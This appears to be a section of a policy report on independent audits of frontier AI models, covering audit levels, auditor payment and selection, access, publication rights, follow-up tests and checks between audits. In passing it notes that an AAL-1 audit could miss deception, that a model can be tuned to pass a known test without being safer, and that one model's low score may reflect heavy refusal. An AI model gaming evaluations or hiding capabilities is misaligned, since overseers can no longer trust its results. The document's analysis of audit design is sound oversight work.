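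Real evaluations don't always fit a single level. METR's Hugging Face investigation used internal records of the kind an AAL-2 audit would need, but it lasted six days and covered one incident. Any one label would either hide the depth of METR's access or overstate how much of the company it examined. The levels are most useful if a report also lists what its method could have missed, because a reader can then see that an AAL-1 auditor who found no deception could not have detected it.

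Higher levels also examine more of the company. An auditor could correctly find that a developer's main product is safe while staff use an internal version with weaker safeguards and wider access to other systems. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which the auditor treats one part as if it represented the whole. Another example is auditing the right model with the wrong settings, since switching on a new tool or loosening a filter can change what a product does even when the model is identical.

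### The developers' case for selective testing

The largest developers favour a more selective approach. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, treats outside assessment as useful "where appropriate" and as a supplement to internal safety work, not a replacement for it. Outside assessment can confirm the developer's own results, test the same claims by different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks.

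The forum thinks outside assessment is most valuable when a model is near a dangerous level of capability, when the developer is trying a new safeguard, or when a subject is highly specialised or classified. If a model falls just below the developer's danger level, an assessor could repeat the tests that led to that result. A reviewer might instead ask whether a hacking competition measures the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles. The forum acknowledges that a review of methods like this would miss a mistake in how the developer ran the test.

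The best argument for being selective about which models to evaluate is that few teams have the expertise to do it. Suppose a qualified team has 40 weeks available in a year. It could spend two weeks on each of 20 models, or eight weeks on each of the five it finds most worrying. The second plan would probably find more serious faults if the team picks the right five.

But under the forum's approach, the developer usually decides whether outside evaluation is needed, using its own tests. GPT-6 Astra scored below OpenAI's warning level on a test of laboratory knowledge, perhaps only because it refused so many questions. OpenAI still brought in SecureBio, but a developer that relied on the raw score might have decided that it didn't need an outside evaluator.

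Giving every frontier model a cheap AAL-1 audit, and a longer one if either the developer or the auditor thinks it looks dangerous, would reduce this risk and still save most of the experts' time. The forum's members, who would pay for these audits, have an interest in keeping their discretion, and many supporters of compulsory audits have an interest in ending it.

### Contract terms: choosing and paying the auditor

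Because the law settles so little, much of what an evaluation can achieve will depend on the contract. The strongest evidence on how to select and pay evaluators comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, which supports random assignment, central payment and surprise re-checks as a package, although it tested pollution auditors rather than AI evaluators.

A developer acting alone could copy part of this by agreeing a fixed fee, paying it whatever the result, and contracting the auditor for several releases so that it cannot drop the auditor after one bad report. AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier evaluation, already prohibits payment that depends on results. The six companies in the accord could go further by paying into a common fund that assigns auditors by lot and has a second team repeat a fifth of each audit. If the repeated work cost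 a fifth as much as the original audit, it would add $100,000 to a $500,000 audit.

The shortage of experts is again the difficulty. A lottery would have to be limited to firms with the right specialism, and with only two such firms it would barely restrict the developer's choice. Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid depending heavily on any one client. A firm that worked equally for all six signatories and nobody else would still get a sixth of its income from each, and losing one could mean laying off staff.

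### Scope and access

Several cases suggest that a narrow scope can damage an audit more than payment from the company under review. Guidehouse's instructions left out the cost to advertisers, and the pymetrics audit left out the company's checks on models already in use. The auditors were competent, but the important questions were outside their assignments, so better auditing would not have answered them. This evidence comes from case studies rather than trials.

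An auditor free to examine anything could run up an unlimited bill, so the contract could reserve a share of the budget for questions the auditor chooses. In a $500,000 audit, a fifth would be $100,000, and the total cost would not rise if the developer accepted fewer of the tests it requested. The public report should also list what the developer excluded from the audit, including internal versions of the model.

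Individual evaluations, such as METR's Hugging Face investigation, provide good evidence that access affects what a tester can find. There is no direct comparison in which equally skilled teams test the same model with different levels of access. Such a comparison would show which kinds of access are worth their cost and risk.

Secrecy is the main objection to deeper access, and a serious one, because a leak could expose the model itself. Auditors could work at the developer's offices or on computers that the developer monitors, as companies do when they examine each other's confidential records before a merger. But a developer that monitors the auditors' work could see the tests and prepare for them. Brundage and colleagues describe a system that protects both the model and the tests. It has been tried with Anthropic and the UK's AISI, but so far only on small models that were not in commercial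 use.

The contract also needs a rule for when a developer withholds information. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion if the developer has no good reason, as financial auditors may do. Otherwise a developer could get a better report by withholding the worst evidence.

### Publication

The case for a right to publish is moderately strong. Three face-analysis companies improved their products after researchers named them, though the developer of the health-risk algorithm began fixing it without that pressure. New York's auditors said some clients withheld audits they had paid for, and even METR felt it needed to stay on good terms with AI companies.

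Developers may reply that an evaluation can contain instructions for an attack. A fixed delay, like the 30 days in the pymetrics contract, would usually deal with this. Brundage and colleagues suggest a redacted version for the public and a complete one for the board and, in some cases, regulators. The developer could correct factual errors but should not be able to remove a conclusion because it disagrees.

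A harder objection is that developers who can't block publication may stop inviting outside evaluators. A contract alone can't solve this, because a company that dislikes the terms can refuse to sign. Customers or governments would have to insist that evaluators have the right to publish. Failing that, a public register could record the start date, scope and auditor of every evaluation, so outsiders would know when a company had commissioned one and kept the result private.

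### Responding to findings and testing the repair

The evidence for an agreed duty to respond is fairly strong. Meta's ad system worked best where it had binding targets, and factories in Surat cut pollution once they had to pay for it. Among frontier developers, the clearest example is OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra, though that is one case and OpenAI controlled both the test and the standard.

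A contract could require the developer to answer every serious finding in writing within, say, 30 days, stating whether it will fix the problem, restrict the model or accept the risk. This has some precedent, since OpenAI has published reasons for rejecting some assessors' advice on gpt-oss. The parties could also agree beforehand which results would delay a release.

Numerical limits can create false confidence. Meta met its targets while its ads reached fewer people, and a developer could train a model to pass a known test without making it safer elsewhere. The auditor should therefore keep some tests private and be able to report a serious problem even if the model stays within the agreed limits. Developers are unlikely to let a contractor decide whether to release a product, but they could promise to take the decision to the board and explain it.

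Re-tests confirm a repair rather than cause one, so the evidence supporting them is of a different kind. Outsiders were able to confirm a repair in the second version of Epic's sepsis model, but AISI could not do so for the release version of GPT-5.5.

The obvious drawback is delay. A contract for a ten-week evaluation could reserve the last two weeks for testing the version the developer intends to release. The auditor would repeat the successful attacks and then look for new ones. If the developer changes the model again, the report should name the version the auditor tested.

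### Checks between audits

The argument for continuing to check an AI system after an audit is that the model, its settings and its users can all change. The evidence for these checks is weaker, since the research on hospital monitoring documents few repairs and includes no trial.

AIUC-1's quarterly tests are a reasonable compromise. A fault that is equally likely to appear on any day of a 13-week quarter would be present for about six and a half weeks on average before the next test, compared with 26 weeks under an annual audit. The test might miss the fault, and someone would still have to repair it. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

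Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse automatically when a developer makes an important change, which would stop a company from advertising an audit of a model it no longer sells. But there is no agreement on how large the change must be. Certificates could lapse every week if every adjustment to a filter counted, and buyers would learn to ignore them. But if only new models counted, a developer could give an old one access to customers' bank accounts and keep its certificate. The contract could name the changes that always require a new test, such as a new tool, a weaker safeguard or wider access to outside systems, and let the auditor check a random sample of the rest.
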